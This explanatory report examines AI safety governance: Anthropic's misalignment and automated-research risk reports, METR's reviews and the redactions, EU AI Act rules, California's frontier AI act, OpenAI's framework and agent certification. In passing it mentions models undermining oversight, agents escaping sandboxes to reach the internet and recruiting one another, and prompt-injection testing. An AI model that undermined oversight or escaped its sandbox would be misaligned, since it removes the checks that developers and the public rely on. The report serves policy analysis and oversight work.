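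Anthropic devotes less than a page specifically to the claim about safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment. Yet this claim covers the most dangerous case, in which a model is misaligned everywhere and nobody has noticed. The company is at least frank about how little protection it expects, giving a rating of "somewhat likely".

Anthropic lists the routes by which misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, which is easier than listing everything Claude might do for millions of users. It then argues in about two pages that the list is sufficient. This claim is a new form of the assumption of bounded function. Stating it as a claim is better than leaving it as an assumption, because a reviewer can then look for a missing route.

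The section also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find mistakes that people missed, but its approval is weak evidence on this subject because the 2024 sketches listed undermining oversight as a possible form of sabotage. RobotCorp's rule about agent-written evidence would exclude the review.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because the models had reached the top of its best tests.

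### Several models in one report

Anthropic can cover several models in one report because it makes the full argument for the most capable ones and discusses the others more briefly. In August it gave the models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2 about a page in the misalignment section. The February argument about automated research applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and anything less capable. Extending an argument to weaker models works well when the argument is about ability, since a weaker model is unlikely to succeed where a stronger one fails, but less well when it is about behaviour, since a less capable model can still be more reckless.

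Anthropic publishes new reports periodically, and a new model can prompt an update in between. Reports go out of date quickly. The August report, for example, describes the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By 5 November, when METR published its review of the section on automated research, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Similarly, METR's review of the February argument came out in May, a month after Anthropic published its update on Mythos Preview, a model the argument did not cover.

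### What METR could see, and what it found

METR is a non-profit that takes no payment for these reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its access to Anthropic has varied between reviews.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the redacted and unredacted drafts and on other internal material. METR agreed with the estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. It also expected that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report because Anthropic revised it between February and March.

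METR was more critical of the February argument that models up to Opus 4.6 posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, judging that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a danger that comes before full automation, when AI makes human researchers much faster.

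For the August report, METR reviewed two sections under very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested minor wording changes but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether the argument follows from the evidence, but not whether the author left something out.

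### How fast Anthropic was moving

The review of automated research was much deeper. METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal test scores, data about training and computing power, and forecasts for future models. It also interviewed staff. The review concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy at which AI speeds up research so much that capabilities improve twice as fast. In August Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

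METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

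The main evidence comes from a capability index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate is that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the index estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

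Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple calculation, AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is just short of the threshold, but the uncertainty range runs from well below the threshold to well above it. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in August that it had not seen a doubling, while Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence in November as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

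Employees who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers such answers hard to interpret, and they clearly do not measure progress directly, since progress was only about twice as fast.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

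### What the redactions hide

Anthropic removes parts of its reports before publishing them. For the pilot, it showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal team that stress-tests its alignment work, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Outsiders could therefore learn whether METR thought anything important was missing.

In November, Anthropic also redacted METR's own assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see the trend in the benchmark scores but cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, or the analysis of what might slow progress. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible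 interpretations, so another group that saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing ways to make faster progress would increase the risk that METR was studying. But that reason is equally consistent with showing the evidence in confidence to a second independent group.

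### Estimating the risk or meeting a bar

The August section on misalignment has most of the parts of a safety case, including claims, supporting evidence and a list of weaknesses, but it doesn't set a level that the risk has to stay below. If Anthropic had been required to show that the risk was still "very low", as in February, the August argument would have failed and the company would have had to reduce the risk or stop. Because the section was part of a risk report, it could record the increase to "low" and still be complete.

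Anthropic changed its policy partly for practical reasons. Its earlier capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. A rule that depends on an ambiguous threshold gives the company a reason to interpret the evidence in its own favour. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public list of safety goals against which the company grades itself.

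Anthropic has been more candid in its reports than a company defending a safety case might be. It disclosed the gap in its classifiers and raised two of its own risk ratings. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a lot of new, sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. This candour supports Greenblatt's prediction that people write more honestly when they do not have to reach a particular conclusion.

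In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that replacing the earlier policy with version 3 broke commitments that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle. For example, when a model reaches the threshold for automated research, the steps Rodriguez lists are stronger protection against theft and monitoring of all AI development inside the company. These would be valuable, but they do not include stopping. A developer that revises its policy several times in a year can also change a threshold as a model approaches it, and Anthropic updated this one between its two reports.

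Anthropic also judges its own work, and its public judgement in August was wrong in a way that favoured the company, which was about to sell shares. The error may have been honest, since the evidence was ambiguous and METR's own staff disagreed about it. It was discovered because Anthropic had invited METR to review its work, which counts in the company's favour. But the correction depended on 11 weeks of access that no rule mentioned in the report guaranteed, and it came after Anthropic had trained two more models.

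Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This lets someone other than the people who wrote the report decide whether to request a review, but the trust had not requested one for the August report when it came out. A review would be more useful if the trust requested it before Anthropic deployed a new model internally, when a bad finding could still change the decision to deploy.

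## What law and certificates ask before release

Most of the safety documents that AI companies publish, such as Anthropic's risk reports, were voluntary at first, but governments have started to require some of them. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

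### Intended purpose and substantial modification

The Act's rules for AI systems depend on each system's intended purpose, a legal version of bounded function. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must state this purpose, including "the specific context and conditions of use". A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

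A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before the provider can sell it. The assessment covers risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. In this respect, the process is closer to the certification of aircraft software than to a safety case.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification.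 It is less clear whether there is one if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Whether an update requires a new assessment depends partly on how many future changes the provider assessed at the start. Those changes may well not include giving an agent a new tool, and CERRE lists external tools among the changes that can affect compliance. It recommends that routine updates not trigger a new assessment, but suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, and such companies would benefit from a lenient rule. The periodic check is still a good idea, because a reviewer who looks at one update at a time could miss a gradual change.

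Assessing each system separately can also miss a risk. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to score patients' risk before surgery. Another vendor's system monitors the patients afterwards and uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds. When an update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, the second system may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. An agent could have the same problem when somebody updates one of its tools.

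The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

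Most systems already on the market on the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company that releases a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for years, unless giving the agent new tools counts as a significant change.

### Companies that build on a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to assess, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by risk, and the Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took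 more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as a firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a licensed chatbot, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the conformity assessment. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the chatbot's original provider to give the firm technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. This is much of what RobotCorp would have needed from Google.

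However, the original provider has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph, which has no such exemption, requires companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and access they will provide. CERRE considers it unclear how the two rules interact.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. The draft is not binding, but if the Commission keeps this rule, a company selling a general office agent will have to exclude hiring decisions in all its materials or assess the agent for that use.

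Another difficulty is that agents can enter a high-risk area without anyone deciding that they should. A manager might ask an office agent to help fill a vacancy, and the agent might start ranking applicants. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody changed the system's purpose, so CERRE wants guidance on who is responsible when nobody did. Limiting an agent's permissions is a partial solution, since an agent that cannot open applicants' files cannot rank them.

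Some dangerous agents will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. RobotCorp's coding agent is intended to write code, which is not on the list, and the agent itself is not a safety component of the robots. A mistake in its code could still injure a technician.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for the most advanced models only briefly, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that gives companies one way to comply. The part on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

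The company first writes a framework that sets its criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why applying these criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin, in case its tests underestimated the model, the model's abilities improve or somebody defeats the safeguards. The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk, so each company chooses its own level. The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

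The company then writes a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company normally has to deliver the report by the time of release and may redact only what national security law requires.

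The Code lists access to tools as a source of risk. Developers must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding. A developer selling an agent that can run code therefore cannot rely on tests of the same model as a chatbot. But the requirement covers only integrations the developer is planning or considering, or knows about from similar models. A customer who connects the agent to an unusual payroll system may create a combination that nobody has tested.

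The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, new kinds of use, serious incidents and near misses. If the developer deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

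Evidence that tests do not predict real behaviour is another ground for an update. OpenAI's finding that its models respected warnings less often in a test than in real coding sessions could be such evidence if the result mattered to the justification.

| Part of a safety case | Counterpart in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | The company defines "acceptable" |
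| Context | Model versions, expected uses, assumptions about products built on the model | Open-ended use instead of one stated setting |
| Hazards | Four named risks and any others the company identifies | Limited to harm on a large scale |
| Argument | A detailed justification | No required structure linking claims to evidence |
| Evidence | Test results, samples, risk estimates, outside reports | The Code specifies it in more detail than the argument |
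| Defeaters | Conditions under which the justification would fail | No explicit duty to search for flaws in the reasoning |
| Residual risk | Risk estimates, a safety margin and assigned risk owners | No general duty to keep reducing a risk once it is acceptable |
| Maintenance | Updates after material changes | Depends on the developer noticing changes in use |
| Review | The AI Office receives the report | Release does not wait for approval |

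The argument is the weakest part, because a company could satisfy the Code with verbal ratings as imprecise as those in Anthropic's risk reports. Gaps in the argument would be easier to find if the company had to state each claim with its evidence.

The Code is stronger on outside scrutiny. Independent evaluators must test the model before release, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be acceptable. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, with an exemption for similarly safe models. It normally cannot delay these evaluators' publications by more than 30 working days. This gives them more protection than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's August section on misalignment.

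The Code also separates the people who run the business from those who check it. Heads of research or product can own the risks, but in the Code's suggested arrangement, the executive who monitors those risks must not also run research or product development. A board committee or similar body oversees both, and someone else assures that body that the process is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of responsibilities as the area most in need of clarification.

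The Code requires a full report starting at release and expects only lighter tests during development, so it would not have required a full report for the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face incident. It also requires a company to report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That deadline would not have helped OpenAI notice the attack sooner, because the five days begin only once the company knows about the breach.

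### California's act and OpenAI's response to both laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, secure their model weights and respond to incidents. They must follow the framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

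The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describes the role of outside evaluators. The act is less clear than the EU Code about whether new tools alone would require a new report. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers send reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use to the state government instead of publishing them.

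The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not require a developer to show that this risk is below any particular level. The published framework describes the company's method, but readers must judge from the transparency report whether it worked for a particular model.

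A developer can use one document for both laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on the California act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a real example. It is the framework the act requires in California, and the public summary of a longer framework in the EU. When it published the document on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for managing the most serious risks.

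OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Some of the definitions include tool use. For example, a model reaches the top cyber tier if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, which rightly places the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold.

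The published document is weaker than the EU Code in several places. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. It says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, while the Code normally requires independent evaluators. It also lets OpenAI skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Under the Code, this exception applies only if the model's tendencies and its affordances, which include tool access, have not materially changed either. Outsiders cannot check whether the longer framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office fills these gaps.

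A list of safeguards is also weak evidence that they work. The framework includes the line "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models have limited access to outside networks. When OpenAI published the framework, agents in its tests had already reached the internet. A safety case would have needed evidence for that claim and someone responsible for withdrawing it once it proved false.

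### Guidance and certificates for agents

The EU Code and the California act concern models and very large harms. Guidance on agents deals more directly with permissions and everyday failures. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles in three groups:

- **Design and development:** least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability.
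- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
- **Operation and monitoring:** runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

OpenAI's July incident involved failures of traceable identity (a shared login), multi-agent stability (agents recruiting one another) and interruptibility (OpenAI had missed a running copy of the research model). A developer could write and test a sub-claim for each principle, such as "staff can stop every copy of this agent within five minutes" for interruptibility.

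An agent could follow all ten principles and still have permission to do something harmful, so the principles are not a safety case by themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for them varies considerably, and that work on multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains is still at the research stage. The principles also divide responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, so somebody has to check that each duty is assigned.

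In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a voluntary approach. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on securing agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. Another NIST project concerns how an organisation can identify an agent and control what it is authorised to do. Such standards could supply checkable evidence for a safety case, such as proof that each agent has its own login, but they would not establish that an agent's permissions are safe for a particular job.

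Companies can also get their agents certified under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for agents. An independent auditor checks the company's policies and safeguards. Outside testers check whether the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection and other attacks, gives harmful or out-of-scope answers, invents facts or makes unsafe tool calls. The certificate lasts a year, and the technical tests take place at least every three months. As with most commercial certificates, the company that wants it pays for it, which gives auditors a reason to please their customers. However, an insurer that has to pay for an agent's failures has a reason to want strict tests.

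Testing every three months is much more frequent than an annual audit, but agents can change faster than that. If a company updates its agent every two weeks, it will release about six versions between rounds of tests, and the outside testers may see only one of them. The standard expects the company to test significant changes itself before deploying them, so until the next outside test, a buyer depends on the company's own judgement about a new model or tool.

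A certificate also cannot cover tools that the testers never saw. If a customer connects a certified support agent to its refund system, the earlier tests give little evidence of how much money the agent could lose. Buyers should ask which model version, tools and permissions the testers used, and treat any difference from their own setup as untested. RobotCorp's rule of repeating its tests after every change to these is stricter than a quarterly schedule.
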